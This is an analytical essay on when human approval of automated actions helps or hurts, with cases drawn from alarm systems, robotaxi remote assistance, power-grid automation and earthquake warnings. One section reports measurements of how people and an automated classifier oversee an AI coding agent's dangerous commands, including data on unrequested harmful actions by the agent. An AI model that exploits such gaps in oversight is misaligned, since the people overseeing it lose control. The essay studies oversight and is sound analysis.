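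The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven people, is closer to a case of prior approval. The system was designed so that one operator had to evaluate gas alarms and decide whether to sound the general alarm to warn the crew. The equipment worked as designed, but the gas detectors set off many alarms at once, and Atkinson writes that the operator on duty, who had 18 months' experience, was overwhelmed.

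Atkinson also objects to the common assumption in safety calculations that people fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten. Engineers often use this figure without real justification. Like the share of errors that a reviewer catches, it can make a human check look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be.

Operators may not agree on which alarms are unimportant and could be removed to reduce overload. Atkinson had 13 qualified operators go through the same simulated emergency and rate 28 alarms on a standard questionnaire, from requiring action to being a nuisance. Their ratings scored about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect agreement), and those of six operators in a second scenario scored about 0.20. Atkinson blames the questionnaire, which nobody had tested properly in nearly two decades of use. Whatever the cause, a designer deciding which approval requests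 to drop should ask more than one operator. A lack of alarms can also be dangerous. In the 2003 North American blackout, a control room's alarm software had failed without the operators knowing.

### Dispatchers and grid operators

Emergency dispatch centres and grid control rooms must be staffed day and night, often in 12-hour shifts. Filling one seat takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. A utility that wants a separate reviewer on duty at all times therefore needs to hire at least five people. Small centres are unlikely to hire that many. Kerr County in Texas, for instance, had two dispatchers on duty when deadly floods struck in July 2025.

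Without a separate reviewer, the approval request goes to someone who is already answering calls or balancing the grid. This can be worse in the early morning, when people are generally least alert. The Texas operators had to order their power cuts between 1 and 2 a.m.

The effect of fatigue in these jobs is much harder to measure. Surveys of burnout and vacancies can show that a workforce is under strain, but designers need to know how many wrong proposals a dispatcher misses in the eleventh hour of a shift compared with the first. Such measurements seem to be scarce.

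The software in the Copenhagen trial flagged only about 11 calls a day across the whole staff, too few to overload anyone, so the trial provides no evidence about the effects of overload. Control rooms could easily collect better evidence by recording the hour of the shift and the number of waiting tasks with each approval, then comparing these with the errors that reviewers miss.

### What a 97% approval rate means

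Anthropic, an AI developer, has measured how approval changes over a long run of requests, although its reviewers were checking code. Its agent Claude Code, which writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue".

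Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show whether they are careless, because it depends on the quality of the proposed commands as well as the quality of the review. If 3% of the commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves exactly 97%, but so does someone who refuses three in every 100 at random and catches almost none of the bad ones. If only one command in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who approves 97% is refusing too many. Nobody can separate the two effects without knowing which commands were bad.

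Other figures give some reason to suspect inattention. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. These users had authorised commands in advance, apparently to avoid interruptions.

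Anthropic then ran an experiment that measures attention directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request, partway through, was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of human approval, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

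| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, which a reviewer who checked only the commands it passed would have had to catch. The testers caught six of these, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the dangerous commands it blocked. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and software tended to miss the same commands, as probably happened with the cardiac arrests in Copenhagen.

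Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the most obvious explanation, but selection may account for part of the drop if people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared.

The overall rate of 13.6% is below the 19% that reviewers had to exceed in the earlier break-even example for a review to justify any delay.

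Trained grid operators would probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. It reports serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

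If the new system's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. This fallback is sensible in software development but would need care in a control room. During a grid emergency, many unusual actions at once could trigger it, and the operator would start receiving requests when they had little time to review them.

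Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose using approval records to test whether human oversight is real. A bank would state how much freedom each AI agent has, and the statement would fail if the logs showed "reflexive acceptance". An auditor would need more than the approval rate to apply this test. Repeatedly approving page-long switching plans in two seconds is better evidence of an operator's carelessness than a 97% approval rate, and failing to catch deliberately planted errors would be better evidence still.

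### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer. This was prior approval, with "hold" as the default if nobody answered. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

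Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m., roughly sunset, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and answers slowed, although Waymo's filing does not connect this to the sunset. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

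Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. The company has not published how many were on duty that evening or how many requests they received, but a rough calculation suggests they could easily fall behind. If all 70 were working and each request took a minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute. With 829 cars on the road, the queue would grow if each car sent more than one request every 12 minutes on average. There were probably fewer cars in the area at any one time and fewer assistants available, but a taxi crossing a blacked-out district can meet several dark signals in 12 minutes.

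The outage became known for its 1,593 "stoppages". California defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. One car can have several, and the 829 cars averaged almost two each. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to confuse stoppages with cars.

Waymo argues that the figure overstates the problem because it includes stops behind other vehicles and in ordinary congestion, and because only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the rest by hand, in at least 63 cases according to SFCTA. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*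 reported that January.

Data are still missing on how often remote assistants told a car not to go and how often they were right. Without both figures, we can't judge whether the confirmations were worthwhile. If assistants refused one request in 1,000, the checks prevented very little for the delay they caused.

### What the city and Waymo made of it

City officials were angrier about the effects on emergency services than about the congestion. According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

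San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained that crews had become "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo told the regulator it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but The Voice of San Francisco's account of Carroll's testimony suggests there were many more.

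Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, contrasted the long hold with the 30 seconds that state law allows for answering such calls. The comparison fairly shows how badly the hotline failed, but the rule covers calls from emergency services, not cars' requests for confirmation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the new state mandates were also still to come at the time of the hearing. Answering the hotline within 30 seconds would have helped crews get individual cars moved, but it would not have cleared the queue of requests that was stopping the cars.

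Waymo accepted responsibility for the poor communication. Its representatives said that the company had delayed cancelling trips so that passengers could reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. They also attributed the slow hotline to the surge in requests for remote assistance. The blackout thus overloaded both the people meant to release the cars and the people meant to help when the cars got stuck.

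Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspects that staff numbers were only part of the problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have lengthened the delays. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order of answers mattered. If the car at the front of a line is answered last, the three behind it stay stuck even after they get their replies. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane is fully driving itself. When no approval came, the car defaulted to waiting in the lane, which was not a safe state.

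Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiments with Mitchell, argues that Waymo's San Francisco outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

Waymo mostly responded by reducing the need for remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars, which then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to product director Chinmay Jain, quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. State officials also required Waymo to supply further details of how it protects riders during operational disruptions, according to a letter from CPUC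 (2026).

This replaces prior approval of each crossing with advance authorisation for a whole region, which makes better use of the time people had. A car at an intersection needed an answer within about a minute, but the first signals had failed five hours before the queue became unmanageable. Someone at Waymo could have spent part of an afternoon deciding how the fleet should behave in a blackout. But a mistake in the new rule would affect every car in the region, whereas a remote assistant's mistake usually affects one.

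### Cars that do not ask

A car that requests help less often will also sometimes proceed when it should have stopped. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways after two incidents in the Bay Area. Three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and there was no collision at the construction site.

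The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that similar incidents occurred on 18 May and that the restrictions and corrections that followed did not prevent new ones. Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

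The freeway incidents show the opposite failure to the one in San Francisco. The freeway cars went where they should not have gone, whereas the cars in San Francisco stopped for permission to do something they could usually do safely. If a system asks for approval only when it is uncertain, reviewers are not asked about the mistakes it makes when it is confident. Nothing in these accounts links the freeway incidents to the software change that followed the blackout, which concerned dark traffic signals, and freeways do not have traffic signals.

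If the cars requested help more often, the queue would return, and freeway speeds leave little time for an answer. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. A remote assistant could help if the car detected the closure early enough to slow down and wait somewhere safe, but these cars may have failed to detect it. The DMV instead withdrew permission for freeway driving until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, a restriction that doesn't depend on a car requesting help or on an assistant being free to answer.

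## The same task done with and without approval

Waymo's account doesn't include figures showing what remote confirmation prevented or how much delay it caused. Half of that evidence exists for restoring electricity after a local fault, because some utilities let software reroute power by itself while others had an operator approve each plan.

### Restoring power after a local fault

A feeder is a local line that carries electricity from a substation to a few hundred or a few thousand customers. When a tree falls on one, everyone on the line can lose power, even though only one stretch is damaged. Software called FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration) reconnects as many customers as it can before a repair crew arrives.

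According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), line sensors locate a fault by measuring the surge of current into it. The software then opens the switches on either side of the damaged stretch. Customers nearer the substation can get their usual supply back, and the software feeds those on the far side from a neighbouring line by closing a switch that normally stays open, so only people on the damaged stretch have to wait for the repair. At Pepco Holdings, a utility company based in Washington, D.C., the software checks what demand was before the fault to make sure that the extra customers will not overload the neighbouring line before it connects them.

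The Department collected results from five utility companies, which used the software 266 times between April 2013 and March 2014. Switching typically took less than a minute when it was automatic, but could take five minutes or more when an operator had to validate the plan. The table compares what happened with estimates of what would have happened without the software. A customer-minute is one customer without power for one minute.

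| | Operator validates | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without the software | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer-minutes, estimate without the software | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer-minutes, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automatic switching is 20 percentage points ahead on customers interrupted, but only six points ahead on customer-minutes. The main reason is probably that the industry counts an interruption only if it lasts at least five minutes.

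Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers for 90 minutes, and the software can reroute power to 550 of them. If it does so in one minute, those 550 do not count as interrupted, and the number of customers interrupted and the customer-minutes lost both fall by 55%. If an operator's check delays the switching until the sixth minute, all 1,000 customers count as interrupted, but the customer-minutes lost still fall by 51% because the 550 were without power for only six minutes each.

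The actual reduction of 35% suggests that operators often approved the plan and restored power within five minutes. For most households, the difference between one minute and six is small. It matters more to utilities, because many states tie part of utilities' income to such statistics.

The two columns also cover different places. CenterPoint, in Houston, required an operator's approval, while Duke, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran the software automatically. NSTAR, which serves the Boston area, switched from approval to automatic operation in 2013. Pepco Holdings had installed the software on its worst-performing lines. The estimated average interruption without the software differed too, at about 65 minutes in the first column and 89 in the second.

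Those estimates may be wrong too, since nobody can observe the outage that would have happened. The Department credits the software with sparing about 270,000 customers an interruption and saving 38 million customer-minutes, but its detailed figures add up to only about 208,000 customers and 18 million customer-minutes.

More importantly, the Department does not report how many faulty plans operators rejected or how many the automatic systems carried out. Its figures help to estimate the drawbacks of approval but not the benefit.

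### Approval as a trial period

NSTAR could have provided a better comparison than the five utilities together, because its results with and without approval would have come from the same network. It tested all 166 of its automatic restoration schemes with an operator validating each plan, and then let them run without approval. The Department does not report the results from before and after the change separately.

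Newer side-by-side figures seem to be scarce, but utilities still move to automatic operation in stages. DTE, which supplies south-eastern Michigan, began a five-year project in 2023 to introduce the software on all 3,300 of its feeders. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), the utility first checks the software's results against real faults. DTE accepts an estimated location within 800 feet of the actual fault or in the same protected section of line. By February 2026, the software was locating faults automatically and suggesting how to isolate them, but DTE had not yet tested its advice on restoring power.

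During such a trial, requiring approval also helps the utility measure how often the software is wrong. Every outage adds evidence, and DTE traces each error to its cause, such as a faulty device or an outdated network model. The delay is partly a result of this measurement, and it can end once the utility has a good estimate of the error rate. Each utility largely has to design these tests itself. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* quotes a representative of EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, as saying that no standard performance tests exist for these systems.

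Some products require approval only for certain plans. In automatic mode, a system made by Oracle (2021) sends the plan to an operator if it detects that the switching would overload equipment. Otherwise, Oracle says, switching starts about 25 seconds into the process. This saves the operator's time for difficult cases, but like Waymo's cars, the software cannot alert the operator to a problem it has missed, such as an overload on a line whose capacity it has recorded wrongly.

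According to T&D World, Alabama Power's system uses only automated switches in its automatic mode, while its advisory mode can recommend plans that use every switch on the network. Approval adds little delay when a crew has to drive to a switch anyway.

### Planned shutoffs and fast-trip settings in California

In dry country, restoring power can be more dangerous than cutting it, because current flowing into a fallen wire or a branch can start a wildfire. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, cuts power to prevent such fires. Managers order planned shutoffs before dangerous weather arrives, and fast-trip settings cut power automatically when something goes wrong on a line.

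For a planned shutoff, computer models first identify places where the forecast meets certain conditions, including sustained wind above 19 miles an hour and relative humidity below 30%. Other models estimate how likely a power line is to start a catastrophic fire there and how quickly the fire would spread. A meteorologist then summarises the forecasts, including those of federal agencies, for an officer-in-charge. The officer has several sources of information and plenty of time to decide whether to approve the shutoff before it happens.

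PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) gives the timing of one such decision. The models began to show a risk on 13 July. PG&E opened its emergency centre at 6 a.m. on 14 July and decided to cut the power at 12:30 p.m. on 15 July. It cut off 5,186 customers, including 151 on a programme for people with medical needs. The first all-clear came about 18 hours after the decision, and restoring power took another 3.6 hours on average.

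PG&E failed to give public agencies the usual 48 to 72 hours' notice, and 16 customers received no notice. Faster approval would not have made the early notice possible, because the forecast worsened only after that window had passed. Before a shutoff two months earlier, PG&E (2026) had identified the dangerous weather about four days ahead.

Federal forecasters also differed in July. The Los Angeles office of the National Weather Service issued a warning of critical fire weather, while the Hanford and Monterey offices mentioned elevated risk but issued no warning. A person with two days to decide can reasonably weigh such differences. PG&E could measure how much this judgment adds by recording how often the officer departs from the models' recommendation and what happens afterwards.

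Fast-trip settings leave no time for human approval. They make a power line's protective equipment more sensitive, so that it cuts the power within a tenth of a second when, for example, a branch falls on the line, according to PG&E (2022). PG&E decides once a day where the fire risk justifies turning the settings on, and nobody approves the individual cuts. The daily decision authorises them in advance and normally expires after 24 hours.

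Even delays too short for a person to notice may matter. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) lists 20 ignitions in very dangerous conditions between 2022 and 2025. In 11 of them, the equipment had a delay of more than 60 milliseconds. The counts alone do not prove that the delay caused these ignitions, because many more lines may have had long delays than short ones. PG&E is now testing settings with no deliberate delay on ten lines.

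### Fires prevented and outages caused

Estimates of how many ignitions the fast-trip settings prevent range from 65% to 82%. They use different comparisons:

| Estimate | Reduction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E, 2021 pilot | 80% | reportable ignitions on lines with the settings, against the previous three-year average |
| PG&E, 2024 | 65% | ignitions in dangerous fire conditions, against 2018–2020 |
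| Independent researchers, 2022–2023 | 82% | ignitions from vegetation on high-risk days, against similar days before the settings |

The middle figure comes from PG&E (2025). The last comes from *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025), which gives a likely range of 67% to 90%. The paper estimates that vegetation would have caused 4.5 times as many ignitions in 2022 and 2023 without PG&E's fire-prevention measures, and that fast-trip settings account for about 80% of the reduction.

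Warner and colleagues assumed, without measuring the effect of planned shutoffs, that a branch touching a line cannot start a fire when the power is off. That is plausible, but it is uncertain how many fires would have started if the power had stayed on.

PG&E inspects the lines before it restores power. After a shutoff in August 2021, PG&E (2021) reported at least ten cases of damage or hazards, at least four of which could have started a fire. After the July 2026 shutoff it found none. The officer could only act on the risk as it appeared at the time, so this result doesn't show the decision was wrong. But a long run of shutoffs with no damage would suggest that the thresholds were too cautious.

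Both methods leave people without electricity. In October 2026, planned shutoffs cut power to nearly 70,000 PG&E customers (CBS News, *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns*). Fast-trip settings cover lines that serve about 2 million customers. In 2025, customers who lost power because of these settings were without it for an average of 137 minutes, according to Filsinger Energy Partners, and PG&E found no cause for about 32% of the outages.

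A related automatic system, which detects fallen wires, cut the power 217 times in 2025. PG&E judged that 45 of these cuts probably prevented a fire. Roughly four in five cuts therefore had no clear benefit, close to the share of false alerts in the Copenhagen trial. A person approving each cut would mostly see unnecessary ones and might start refusing them.

Excluding the worst days, the average PG&E customer's time without power rose from 96 minutes in 2015 to 276 in 2024, then fell to 224 in 2025. The monitor attributes the rise partly to fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs, and partly to PG&E moving money from reliability to fire prevention. Outages carry their own risks, and the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, or Energy Safety (2024), has told PG&E to evaluate how the fast-trip settings affect safety.

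Comparing the two methods can't isolate the effect of approval, because they serve different purposes. PG&E describes planned shutoffs as a last resort for severe weather such as high winds, and fast-trip settings as useful when vegetation is so dry that any fault could start a fire. A planned shutoff cuts power to everyone on a line even if nothing touches it. Fast-trip settings cut power only after a fault, which may already have caused a spark. Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings leave about 18% of the ignition risk, and suggest adding planned shutoffs on the most dangerous days.

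People normally have a say before the power comes back on after a fast-trip outage, because a crew usually inspects the line first. In a 2025 trial, crews could skip this inspection if updated weather data showed that the risk had fallen. They did so successfully 11 times. Two of those outages lasted less than five minutes, and the other nine averaged 21 minutes.

Inspections can also miss the fault. The monitor reviewed PG&E's investigations of 39 ignitions from March to September 2025. In five cases, the suspected cause was that someone restored power to a line that still had a fault after contact with vegetation. A utility that uses automatic restoration in fire-prone areas has good reason to suspend it on dangerous days, but it should not assume that a human check removes the risk.

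### Why earthquake warnings cannot wait

Earthquakes send out two main kinds of wave, fast P-waves that do little damage and slower S-waves that bring most of the strong shaking. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs with partners on the West Coast, detects the P-waves when they reach the nearest sensors and sends a warning that can arrive before the S-waves.

S-waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If a warning system takes five seconds to detect an earthquake and five more to deliver the alert, people within about 35 kilometres feel the shaking first. If a reviewer looked at the alert for ten seconds, that distance would double to 70 kilometres, and the area without any warning would be four times as large. A one-minute review would increase the distance to about 245 kilometres, beyond which only a very large earthquake is likely to do much damage. Officials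 who authorise flood or fire warnings usually have far longer to decide.

Delivering an alert already uses up some of the warning time. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that phone apps generally deliver alerts within five seconds, but that alerts sent through the government's wireless system often arrived after the shaking had started. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) also found many reports of alerts arriving later than the system's publication times would suggest.

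People decide beforehand when to send earthquake warnings. The phone app warns users of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more if at least weak shaking is forecast where they are, according to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*. The wireless system requires at least magnitude 5.0 and light shaking. Engineers also test proposed software changes by replaying recordings of past earthquakes, as *Shakealert Earthquake Early Warning* explains, so they can spend days examining a decision that the system will later make in seconds.

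During an earthquake, the system has to check its own results by comparing readings from several stations and using more than one method to estimate the earthquake's size and location. The methods have different weaknesses. *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences* describes one method that handles large earthquakes well but cannot process two at once, and another that finds pockets of strong shaking but can trigger warnings over too large an area. But two of ShakeAlert's methods use readings from the same network of seismometers, so bad data can cause errors in both.

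### The earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent phones in California and Nevada a warning of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. An official quoted in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* called it the first alert of this kind sent without an earthquake. The USGS quickly cancelled it, which was a form of review after the alert had gone out.

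The system had misread signals from five stations. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against false signals were too weak to stop the alert.

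The five stations gave weaker confirmation than their number suggests, because the three with the communications fault provided little more evidence than one. Three separate failures were enough to cause the false alert. If each failure had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening at a given moment, three together would be a million times as likely as five.

Members of Congress asked the USGS what safeguards check unusual readings before the public receives an alert (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). A person on duty would have seen the same five readings and had no time to phone anyone in Nevada. A better safeguard would be software that detects a shared communications fault or checks whether neighbouring stations are recording no shaking. The USGS says it is changing how its software identifies false triggers.

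Sometimes a slightly longer automatic delay would be enough to prevent a false alarm. In August 2026, a private institute in China sent a magnitude-7.7 alert for a magnitude-4.7 earthquake. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the institute estimated the magnitude at 7.7 after five seconds, 6.4 after six and 3.7 after seven. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the alarm. In that time, the S-waves would have travelled another seven kilometres. The institute could test such a delay on past earthquakes to see how much warning time it would lose.

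### How often the warnings are right

Nobody runs a version of ShakeAlert with human approval, but seismologists can check its alerts against a full analysis of each earthquake. That analysis shows roughly what a perfect reviewer with unlimited time would have decided. The available counts use different definitions:

| Area and period | Alerts or detections | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast, October 2019 to September 2023 | 95 detections of magnitude 4.5 or more | 7, of which 6 were real earthquakes in the wrong place | 3 badly located, 4 not detected |
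| California, October 2019 to August 2024 | 106 true alerts | 3, all real earthquakes in the wrong place | 8 |

The first row comes from *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024), and the second from *CEEWS*, a presentation by Marty, a seismologist at Berkeley. For the period in the first row, the Congressional Research Service reports 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes, because it counts as missed five earthquakes whose magnitude the system underestimated.

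Based on the California figures, even a perfect reviewer would have delayed all 109 alerts and could have improved only three. Rejecting those three outright would have been wrong, since each concerned a real earthquake. The reviewer could have done nothing about the eight missed earthquakes, because the system produced no alerts to review.

Most of the missed earthquakes were at the edge of the sensor network, so adding sensors would help more than having reviewers. Money for sensors may be harder to find because the White House has proposed cutting $25.2 million from ShakeAlert's 2027 funding, according to KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026). Congress had not made a final decision by late November.

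These counts do not include alerts that are correct but unnecessary. In June 2026, more than a million people received a warning of an earthquake in Mendocino County (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*). The alert gave the magnitude as 6.0 instead of 5.6, and people in San Francisco felt little (Barmann, 2026, *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*). Such alerts might lead people to ignore later ones. *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* (2025) notes that little research has examined the harm alerts do, and that it is still unclear which alerts the system should try to avoid.

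Japan's national earthquake early warning system issued 17 public warnings between October 2007 and December 2010, according to Shimoyama, Hirano and colleagues in *Performance of Earthquake Early Warning of JMA*. After the magnitude-9.0 earthquake of March 2011, aftershocks often struck in different places at almost the same time, and the software mixed them up. The system issued 27 false alarms by the end of that year. Kodera, Hayashimoto and colleagues (2021) write that the original methods had been accurate until those earthquakes exposed their weaknesses.

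Some false alarms still occurred. In 2018, two small tremors at nearly the same moment set off a warning of a strong earthquake in Tokyo, according to The Citizen's *Japan’s vaunted alert system runs up against limits*. The Japan Meteorological Agency also warns that a reading from a single seismometer can cause a false alarm, for instance after lightning or an equipment failure.

The Japanese and American error rates are not directly comparable because the two systems define false warnings differently. In 2011, Japan counted a warning as false if the system predicted strong shaking but no place had more than fairly weak shaking. ShakeAlert's definition depends on whether a real earthquake occurred close to the predicted time and place. By the Japanese standard, the Mendocino alert could count as true or false, depending on how hard the ground shook near the epicentre. Japan's experience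 shows that a system with a good record in quiet years can still perform poorly during a major disaster, when many earthquakes happen at once.

### Comparing systems without random assignment

Operators usually choose where or when to use automation, which can distort comparisons. PG&E, for example, turns on fast-trip settings when the fire risk is high. When Warner and colleagues compared all days and all lines in high-risk areas, adjusting for estimated risk, the settings appeared to prevent 32% of ignitions, a result that could have been due to chance. When they compared similar lines on high-risk days only, the estimate rose to 82%. The 32% estimate is probably too low because the adjustment missed some of what makes those days dangerous.

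To make the better comparison, Warner and colleagues trained a model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019, before PG&E introduced most of its new measures. They used it to estimate how likely each line was to start a fire on a given day. This is much more convincing than comparing Houston with Boston, but it still depends on the model's risk estimates, and their range of 67% to 90% does not account for errors in those estimates.

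Utilities could often get stronger evidence with little extra effort. A company that plans to automate hundreds of feeders over several years could draw lots to decide the order, and the feeders still waiting would be a fair comparison group. It could also randomise individual faults, as the Copenhagen researchers did with emergency calls. For plans that pass the safety checks, the software would act at once in half the cases and wait for an operator's approval in the other half.

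Random assignment would measure the delay well, but measuring the errors that operators catch would take longer because good software makes few. If one plan in 200 is dangerous, a group of 133 operations, half the number in the Department of Energy's report, has about an even chance of containing no dangerous plans. The utility could learn more from the same outages by recording every plan that an operator rejects and testing it afterwards in a simulator.

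Some failures are too rare even for that. A utility might restore power after thousands of local faults without ever facing the collapse of a whole grid, and no company would deliberately cause a collapse to compare responses with and without approval.

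## Power-grid failures and the minutes operators had

After a grid collapses, investigators can use measurements, switching logs and recorded phone calls to reconstruct much of the failure second by second. They can then work out how long the operators had, what they knew, and whether a manual step made a difference. In most of the failures below, no software had proposed an action, so the operators had to decide what to do themselves. A person who only approves a proposal can skip some of that work, but still has to notice the request, understand it and answer in time.

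### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides summarising the official investigation, calls it the first European blackout in which the underlying problem was excessive voltage.

The trouble began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing across a network. At 12:03 p.m. the voltage in Spain began to swing about 0.6 times a second, which lasted nearly five minutes. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, attributes this to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz that probably had a fault in its controls. At 12:19 a slower oscillation followed, in which large parts of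 the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds. At times the voltage on Spain's main 400-kilovolt network fell to about 375 kilovolts.

Oscillations can grow until equipment disconnects, so the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed on a way to damp them. Operators reduced exports to France and Portugal and changed the settings of a direct-current link to France. They also connected 11 more transmission lines in Spain, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

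The side effect comes from reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A surplus in one area raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it. A high-voltage line produces some reactive power whenever it is switched on, and it uses more of it as it carries more current. Connecting extra lines therefore added reactive power, while cutting exports left many lines carrying little current, so they used less of it.

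A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power and so lowers the voltage. Spanish operators switched these reactors by hand. They disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and began reconnecting them at 12:22 as the voltage recovered. They also asked a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

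| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:22 | voltage starts to rise; operators begin reconnecting reactors |
| 12:30 | voltage is still within Spanish limits, but rising |
| 12:32:00 | voltage starts to rise quickly, with about 58% of reactor capacity connected |
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
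| 12:33:17 | another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are lost |
| 12:33:24 | the grid collapses |

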